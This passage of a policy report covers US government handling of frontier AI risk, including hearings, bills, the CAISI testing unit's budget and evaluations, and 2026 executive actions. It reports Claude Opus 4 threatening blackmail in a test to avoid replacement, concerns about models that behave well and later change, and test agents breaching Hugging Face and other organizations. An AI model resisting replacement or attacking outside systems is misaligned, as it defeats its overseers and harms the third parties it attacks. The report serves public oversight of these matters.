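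| Election Deepfakes | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) |
| Insiders' Perspectives | Helen Toner (Georgetown), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) |

The hearings on journalism and election deepfakes dealt with near-term issues. Senators heard the starkest warnings about long-term risk at the second hearing. Wasil and Durgin quote Bengio's testimony there that loss of control could emerge "in as little as a few years". They also quote Amodei's testimony that a powerful enough system without safeguards might threaten all of humanity.

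Leach's conclusion that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry depends on how they are counted. In the text, Leach attributes ten of 16 participants to industry, but the paper's table lists 21 witnesses. Leach classifies eight of the 21 as tech industry only. Including everyone with a past or present tie to the industry brings the total to 13, but some of them were critics of the industry. Bengio, for example, had signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

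Leach found three ideas in the testimony that industry witnesses and senators shared. The first was that AI would bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at the next hearing Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses without that caveat. The second was that nobody could stop AI. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies build technology with American values and that strict regulation belongs to other countries' systems.

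These ideas affect which risks Congress is likely to regulate. Montgomery recommended "precision regulation", which means rules for particular uses of AI rather than for the technology itself. That could work well for hiring or lending, but it would not cover harm that a model does during training or testing, before anyone has put it to use.

Leach's argument that senators took these ideas from industry is less well supported. Senator Cory Booker said at the first hearing that there was no way to put the AI genie back in the bottle, two hearings before Dally of Nvidia used the same image. Leach also gives representative passages but doesn't report how often such views appeared, so the paper is good evidence that senators held these views but can't show that the views outweighed the warnings.

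Blumenthal was also less resigned than Leach suggests. He said he didn't expect developers to pause, and he compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. But in September 2023 he and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to get a license.

Leach mainly complains that speculation about the future distracted senators from present harms such as scams and discrimination. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that Congress neglects long-term risk. Both can be right, because senators could spend hours discussing what AI might one day do without deciding what to require of anyone.

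Hearings have since become much more common. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counts 102 AI-related witnesses before Congress in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Industry supplied 37 percent of the 2025 witnesses, more than any other group, and academics 15 percent. By Leach's narrow count, industry supplied 38 percent of the witnesses at the six Senate hearings, so their witness lists were fairly ordinary by later standards.

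Senators also took evidence at nine closed forums that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, ran in late 2023. Most covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright, but one in December dealt with alignment and what its organizers called doomsday scenarios.

Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published their conclusions in 2024. They acknowledged that experts disagreed about what general AI meant. As Wasil and Durgin report, the senators encouraged Senate committees to define it, estimate its likelihood and the size of its risks, and develop a policy framework from the results. This went further than the 2016 council did because it gave the job to people who can write laws, though the committees were not required to do it.

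The same year, four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, published a framework on extreme risks. They were mainly concerned that frontier models could help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

The House covered more subjects but said less about such risks. Its bipartisan task force on AI, led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu of California, published its report in December 2024. The report includes chapters on privacy, civil rights, health care, agriculture and small business, but none on loss of control.

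### A House hearing on China, June 2025

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party spent 100 minutes on advanced AI at *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, a hearing about competition with the party. The chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened by saying AI was at the center of a new Cold War.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who lobbies on AI policy, told the committee that the United States was in two races. One was with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was "humanity against time", because people might lose control of superintelligent systems whichever country built them. He asked Congress to set up a classified program to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons.

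Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described an experiment in which researchers had the company's Claude Opus 4 model work as an assistant at a fictional firm and let it read emails. The emails implied that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive kept it running. Clark said that the researchers had designed an extreme situation and that nobody had seen such behavior in real use.

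Fourteen members asked questions. Most asked about chips, electricity, jobs, espionage or state laws, but four raised the possibility that an AI system might act against its operators or escape their control:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, played a film clip of a machine army and said he was writing an AGI Safety Act.
- Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked whether a model could behave well for months and then change. Clark said that it could, and that checking one model for this would take an Anthropic team about a month.
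- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI systems that do their own research. Clark replied that nobody would want a system that occasionally tries blackmail to design its successor.
- Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether any country's loss of control could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she requested written answers.

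Krishnamoorthi said his bill would require general AI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people. The blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, agreed with the aim but objected that nobody knows how to ensure either. If that is right, strictly enforcing the bill would effectively ban general AI until researchers solved the problem, while loose enforcement would do very little.

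Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, asked whether safety would slow the country down. Clark said he had seen no such tradeoff, because buyers prefer reliable products, as they prefer cars with airbags. Thomas Mahnken, a defense strategist, said too much emphasis on safety absolutely could slow development.

Clark's analogy works for faults that hurt the customer, but less well for a model that helps a stranger make a weapon, since the weapon may never harm the buyer. Clark seemed to accept a tradeoff later in the hearing. When Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked about mandatory outside checks for high-risk systems, Clark said the question showed how hard it is to weigh safety against speed. He thought it was too early for a mandate because the government and industry had not yet agreed on the tests.

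Observers disagreed about how significant the hearing was. The newsletter Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* praised an awareness among lawmakers that would have been "unthinkable just months ago", while thezvi heard mostly rehearsed talk about beating China, with some excellent questions mixed in. The transcript fits both descriptions. Because the committee's job is to study competition with China, the emphasis on China is weak evidence of how the same members would have discussed AI elsewhere.

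### What became law

Congress has passed one prominent law on harm from generative AI, the Take It Down Act. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or deepfakes. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

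The act's sponsors had victims who could testify, and they were extending a familiar kind of criminal law. The act also required almost nothing of AI developers, because its duties fall on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them.

Tech companies could still offer tools for making the images, and in early 2026 users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated them in large numbers. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes investigations abroad and renewed pressure on US lawmakers. In April 2026, members of Congress were still asking whether to outlaw AI-made pornography of real people.

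Other bills on near-term issues have fared no better than those on long-term risk. Members have repeatedly introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act since 2019, but it has not become law. It would require companies to assess the automated systems they use for important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan.

In 2025 Congress came closer to blocking state regulation of AI than to regulating AI developers itself. House Republicans included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a large budget bill, which passed the House by one vote. In the Senate, backers tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, and Transformer reported that the sum at stake might fall from $42.5 billion to $500 million. Senators then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. States had been legislating quickly. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* counts 131 state AI laws in 2024, up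 from 49 in 2023.

Most proposals on long-term risk stalled early. Neither the Romney framework nor the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024 became law. The act's sponsors wanted to write the government's AI Safety Institute into law and have federal officials develop common standards with allied countries.

The main exception is in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Congress passes a defense act every year, so members can attach provisions that might never get a vote of their own. This one requires the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee must forecast progress toward general AI, assess what rival countries are doing, and propose how the military should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

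This is a rare case of Congress writing general AI into a statute, but its scope is narrow. The committee looks at the Defense Department's own use of AI and at foreign threats. Congress directed the government to pay more attention to AI and learn more about it, but gave the committee no authority over what companies build and added no other legal power over developers.

### Counting bills and documents

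Counting bills by type of risk might be one way to compare Congress's priorities. The largest attempt uses AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policy documents at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Researchers at MIT used a language model to rate how well about 1,000 of these documents covered each risk in a standard list. Most of the documents are proposals from the US federal government.

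According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Subdomain*, the documents most often covered security vulnerabilities, governance failures, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency. They least often covered AI welfare, risks from interactions between AI systems, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

This ranking doesn't settle the comparison. MIT's list has separate entries for AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes and for AI with dangerous capabilities, but neither these risks nor fraud and discrimination are among the five most or five least covered. The leading categories also include both sides of the comparison, since a bill on security vulnerabilities might protect a hospital's chatbot or keep thieves from stealing a frontier model.

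The MIT researchers warn that the model that rated the documents tended to find coverage wherever a document used governance language, which may help explain why governance failure ranks so high. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, which describes the pilot study, says the team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The archive is also uneven. *Introducing AGORA* says that when the archive opened in 2024, it was most thorough on federal laws and regulations from 2020 to 2023.

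Law firms' lists of bills are limited in a different way, because their categories can group together bills about different risks. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) has one section for civil liberties and consumer protection and another for restrictions on developers and deployers. The second could include both a bill on children's chatbots and a bill on loss of control.

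Even a perfect count of AI bills would be a weak sign of how much Congress prioritizes AI, because introducing a bill takes little effort and some members do it mainly to make a point. A count gives a bill that never got a hearing the same weight as the Take It Down Act, and it can miss a few lines on general AI in a defense act hundreds of pages long. Counting words has a similar flaw, because members talk about whatever their committee covers or whatever is in the news that week.

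Still, statements, hearings and laws all show that long-horizon risk has had a small but real place in Congress, and that it gets less attention as the work gets closer to binding anyone. Attention to near-term issues also drops steeply. Votes are better evidence than counts because floor time is scarce and leaders decide how to use it. In 2025 they used it for intimate deepfakes and for whether to stop states from regulating AI. The Romney framework, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the Blumenthal-Hawley licensing plan never reached the floor of either chamber.

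## The budget, staff and output of the federal testing centre

The main federal office for testing what frontier models can do is a small unit of the Commerce Department, now called CAISSI. Congress decides each year how much to spend on this work, and the unit received $10 million in fiscal 2026. It also lost two directors within four months, and White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. Officials' stated priorities can be checked against the unit's budget, staffing and publications.

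### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in November 2023, just after President Biden signed his main order on AI. Its job was to develop tests and guidance for safe AI. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it examine new models before and after release, and late that year the institute and its British counterpart published results from joint tests of a model from each company.

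In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An early draft of the announcement kept "safety" in the name and left the unit's responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The final version was more combative, and ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint about "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". The institute had never had the power to regulate anyone, but Lutnick had promised a few days earlier that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

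The center's tasks changed more than its legal position did. Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told it to compare American models with those of adversaries, look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and argue against foreign regulation the department considered burdensome. The list does not mention loss of control, although Biden had asked the institute in an October 2024 memorandum to test whether models could act maliciously on their own. Focusing on "demonstrable" risks also favors dangers that testers can show in current models over those that people expect from later ones.

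An advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive was still relieved by the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described it as continuing the institute's core mission under a new name, which was accurate for cyber and biological testing.

By October 2026 the unit had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following Trump's instruction to stop saying "AI". NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists nearly the same tasks, word for word, as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". That autumn NIST announced one publication from the center that went beyond this list, guidance on how developers should prepare for incidents while training and evaluating models, which is close to the problem of loss of control.

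### How the center tests a model

The center has no right to see anyone's model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. For American models whose weights are secret, staff send questions and tasks through a cloud service, much as a paying customer would. To measure capabilities, they use versions with the developer's external filters for dangerous requests switched off, because the filters would hide what the model can do and an attacker might find a way past them. Refusals that the developer has trained into the model stay in place.

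The center needs no agreement with the developer to test an open-weight model, because anybody can download the model's weights. Staff copy the weights to servers they control and repeat some of the developer's published tests to make sure they have set the model up properly.

Developers get feedback in return. In September 2025, OpenAI said the center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes the company's 2026 agreement as covering joint work on testing methods as well as tests for national security.

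The center cannot make a company hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault, and no one else in government has to act on its results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the center had only a peripheral role when the administration restricted two Anthropic models in 2026, although its staff seem to have tested one of them days earlier.

### An example: GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is a good example of the center's work. Staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, through nine capability tests and compared it with other models, mostly American. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

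| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Attack the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
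| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

ExploitBench covers 41 real vulnerabilities. For each one, the model gets a vulnerable copy of the software and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for up to 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to making the target run any program the attacker chooses.

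GLM-5.2 kept up with the American models in science and mathematics but fell well behind in hacking and long programming tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, which the center wrote and keeps private so that no developer can train on it, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Corrections like this are the best argument for government testing. The center had found a larger discrepancy in April, when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. The model appeared about two months behind the American frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but about eight months behind on tests the center had committed to in advance (CAISI, 2026).

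To turn many test results into one number, the center borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

Staff find the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then put ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In the April evaluation, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task where DeepSeek has an even chance.

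The formula assumes that a model has one general ability. The scores in the table suggest otherwise, since GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.8 in mathematics but scored little more than half as high on ExploitBench. The center therefore calculates a separate score for cyber skills. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber skills to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

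Staff also tested safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks that asked it to build attacks without stating a bad motive. It answered sensitive biological questions far more often than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model like GLM-5.2 can also remove its refusals, so it may be easier to misuse than these results suggest.

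A week later the center and its British counterpart reported on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test was to break into a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts and averaged 17, against 28.5 for the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) cautions that the network had no active defenders and that noisy attacks carried no penalty.

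These tests mostly measure how far a model gets with a task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that this can miss serious errors. An agent may book the right flight but do something badly wrong in the process. The GLM-5.2 report includes a test of whether an outsider can hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails or documents, but no test of whether the model would deceive its operators, copy itself or resist being shut down.

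### Two directors and a halt to public reports

In April 2026 the Commerce Department hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to run the center. The White House removed him after four days. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

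Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned on July 20 (Axios, *Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), nobody gave a reason. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited press reports that the White House had ousted Fall too, but the Commerce Department confirmed only a resignation. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST in June, also took charge of the center. In November the center still had no permanent head, and the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House.

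The center stopped publishing model assessments in June, the week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, though staff continued to test models internally. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told it to stop publishing while agencies implemented the order, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work but did not explain the halt. In May, the White House had told the center to take down an announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

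Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed account of which models can break which software might help an attacker choose one. But the center had been publishing scores and summaries, which are much less useful to an attacker than working exploits. On June 30, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued in *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the center's research strengthens American companies that build models and tests.

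The halt was partial. The GLM-5.2 report appeared on July 17 and the Kimi K3 report on July 23, both after the instruction. Like the DeepSeek report, both evaluated Chinese models, using American ones for comparison. As of mid-November, NIST's list of AI news showed no later model evaluations. Americans could therefore learn much more from their government about the dangers of Chinese systems than about those of the American systems most of them use.

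Even the reports on Chinese models covered less than before. Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the center to study whether such models repeat Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. CAISI's earlier evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking included a score for this, but the GLM-5.2 report did not. In August, Khanna asked the Commerce Department to justify the halt and say whether it would keep testing for propaganda.

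Britain's AI Security Institute kept publishing. It had already released its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests. In summer 2026 it also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

### Money and staff

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The budget was just as small under Biden, so Trump's return to office does not explain it. The $10 million is about half a percent of what Congress gave NIST as a whole.

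An Associated Press report in La Nación, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, puts the center's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer, which also counts a $10 million loan over two years from a federal fund for modernizing technology, puts the American total for 2026 at about $15 million and the British institute's budget at almost six times as much. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. The US economy is about eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain's appropriation is some sixty times larger as a share of national output.

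The British institute has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer, so it also spends considerably more per person. The center has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who once led work at OpenAI on aligning models with human intentions. But people who can do this work can earn far more at a private company. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, made that point to the House Science Committee in July 2026 and said the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who questioned him, thought the center would eventually need about $100 million a year.

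Money probably doesn't explain the whole difference in influence. Britain's institute has no regulatory powers either, but its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and the American center with none, in the safety documents for their 2026 models GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable.

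### Other federal spending on AI

The Commerce Department spends far more on promoting technology than on the testing center. In mid-2026 its semiconductor research office signed a $500 million award with one company, SandboxAQ, which applies AI and quantum physics to scientific problems. That is fifty times the center's annual appropriation, although the award is a one-time payment from a fund that Congress created in 2022. NIST is also paying MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, to help manufacturers and infrastructure operators adopt AI. Some of the testing center's work supports adoption too, including an agreement to evaluate models that federal agencies might buy.

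Federal spending on AI safety research is harder to measure than the center's budget, which pays mainly for testing and standards. The National Science Foundation, which funds university research, has made grants for safe machine learning, and the Energy Department's laboratories study risks from AI while also using it for science under the Genesis Mission. Much of this research serves several purposes, so any total would depend heavily on what one counted. For example, a grant for making image recognition harder to fool might improve a self-driving car, a weapon or a safeguard on a frontier model.

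It also leaves out classified work. The center leads only unclassified evaluations, and the National Security Agency and the nuclear weapons laboratories could be spending much more on secret tests. Outsiders have had little success in finding out. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the National Cyber Director's office declined to give the Protect Democracy Project key documents about its voluntary testing program. The nonprofit had sued for them and had reached an agreement with the government in September.

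Congress set the center's $10 million for fiscal 2026 before that summer's AI incidents, so the amount doesn't reflect how members reacted to them. The fiscal 2027 appropriation is the first that could. But lawmakers left the budget flat for three years while the models the center had to test became much more capable.

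## How the government responded to the AI incidents of 2026

Between April and December 2026, federal officials faced a series of AI announcements, break-ins and software failures, and they sometimes responded within days. They mostly asked developers to cooperate, and the one order that forced a developer to withdraw models lasted 18 days. The dates of these events are public, so readers can measure how long each decision took and compare the events that came before it.

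### Mythos and the postponed order

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, it had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could repair their systems before such tools became widely available.

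Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reports that the White House was already working on AI security and sped up because of Mythos. Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff, led the effort. On April 17 she and other officials met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and discussed Mythos. They were interested partly because the administration wanted more agencies to use the model to search their own networks for flaws.

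Officials disagreed about how much say the government should have before a company released a model. An early draft of the order would have made government review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware. Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 that gave the government 90 days with each model, but he called off the ceremony at the last minute. "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). He also worried that the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China.

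David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and other technology leaders had reportedly called Trump to object, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. Under the order, the government would have at most 30 days with a model, down from 90.

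In the published accounts, the clearest change between May and June is the shorter review. The mandatory version appears at an earlier stage, so the accounts don't show that the calls made the system voluntary. Their descriptions of what the callers wanted are also secondhand.

The order came 46 days after the April 17 meeting and at most 62 days after Anthropic's announcement. Biden's Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose its reporting rule for developers. This comparison slightly overstates how quickly Trump's officials moved, because a binding rule takes more legal work than an order addressed to agencies, and because they had started before Mythos appeared.

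### How the order works

Trump gave several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), 60 days to set up a process for reviewing models. Under the text that the White House published, it has five steps:

1. The agencies build a classified set of tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides what makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
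3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The government and the developer choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Because the tests and the threshold are secret, a developer can't be sure whether its model is covered unless it asks.

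Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Congress could still create a licensing system, and agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

Much of the order is about fixing software flaws. Trump told the Treasury to work with other agencies, AI companies and infrastructure operators to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by July 2. When several groups scan the same software for flaws, they can duplicate each other's work, or one group can publicize a flaw before anyone has a fix. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, and distribute the most urgent patches first. Trump also told CISA to issue binding instructions to civilian agencies and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools.

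He provided no new money for any of this. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027. It also said the reviews could fail if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria for covered models were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the problems. Even a system that worked would carry a risk, because federal computers would hold sensitive details about models and software flaws that spies and criminals would want.

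Others thought the order gave the government too much influence. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objected to the government's role in choosing who gets early access. He warned that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware.

### The 18-day export ban

Anthropic was already in such a conflict. It had insisted on limits to how the military could use its models, and in March the Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government told Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’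 order* (2026).

The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, as the German broadcaster DW reported. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when it happens inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for every customer.

Anthropic said officials were worried about a possible way around the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from helping with certain cyber tasks. It called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. On June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that a license was "no longer required" for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, in a letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

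The Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on two American models less than two weeks after Trump disclaimed licensing. It could do so because it used export law, which his disclaimer did not cover. Greenberg Traurig described the directive as the first known use of export powers of this kind.

The government acted quickly, issuing the directive three days after Fable 5's launch. But export law is a poor fit for the problem, because the worry was that users might get around a safeguard, and an American criminal can do that as easily as a foreign one. Outsiders can't tell how much the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic influenced the decision. However, the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, which suggests that its concern went beyond one company.

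Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". The episode probably made the June order less voluntary in practice, because developers now knew that if they declined a review, the government could block their products by other means. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the ban might affect companies' compliance.

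### A finished framework that nobody can read

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. On August 3 the White House said that they had met the deadline, and it scheduled a meeting with companies for the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Unlike the tests and the threshold, the framework is not classified, but the White House did not publish it. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House in a letter to release it.

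At least one developer, OpenAI, used the process within about a month. It submitted GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the level of cyber capability that the company calls critical. The review was voluntary, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Axios that the company "of course did it." NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* reports that he found the process productive. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* notes that neither the companies nor the government is required to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place.

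Other signs of use are indirect. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). In September the National Cyber Director's office reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, quotes a senior US official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

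If that official was right, early American review had become routine by September, at least for the largest developers. The policy may also reduce the total amount of testing. The British institute has a much larger budget and staff than CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, but it can't use them on a model it receives a few days before launch. Early American review doesn't have to prevent British testing, since British testers examined Astra before its release.

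### The July attack

In mid-July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to an August 2026 investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents had probably done it. The incident was a limited and temporary loss of control, and for about a week OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked another company.

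On July 30, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, and that the company had paused training of its latest models.

At first the federal government did little in public. On August 4, about three weeks after the attack, OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available for government work, although one of them had been involved in it. The service had passed the federal security review for cloud products (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Officials did not publicly use the government's buying power to demand better containment of agents.

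The next day, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized an "ad-hoc" strategy. Because the measures were secret, it is hard to say whether the government was inactive in August or negotiating quietly.

### The Accord of September 29

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Israeli news site ynet, in *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*, names the six leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

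Each company promised four layers of control and audit, including strong internal controls over what its models can do and whether they keep to the goals and principles set for them. The companies also agreed to have an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the Accord.

Internal controls are a sensible answer to the July attack, because the agents escaped during OpenAI's own testing and a government review shortly before a product's release may come too late to prevent that. But nobody outside the companies has set a standard for the controls, so an auditor could confirm that a company followed its procedures even if those procedures were poor. The voluntary commitments that Biden obtained in 2023 were more specific because they named the dangers that companies agreed to test for.

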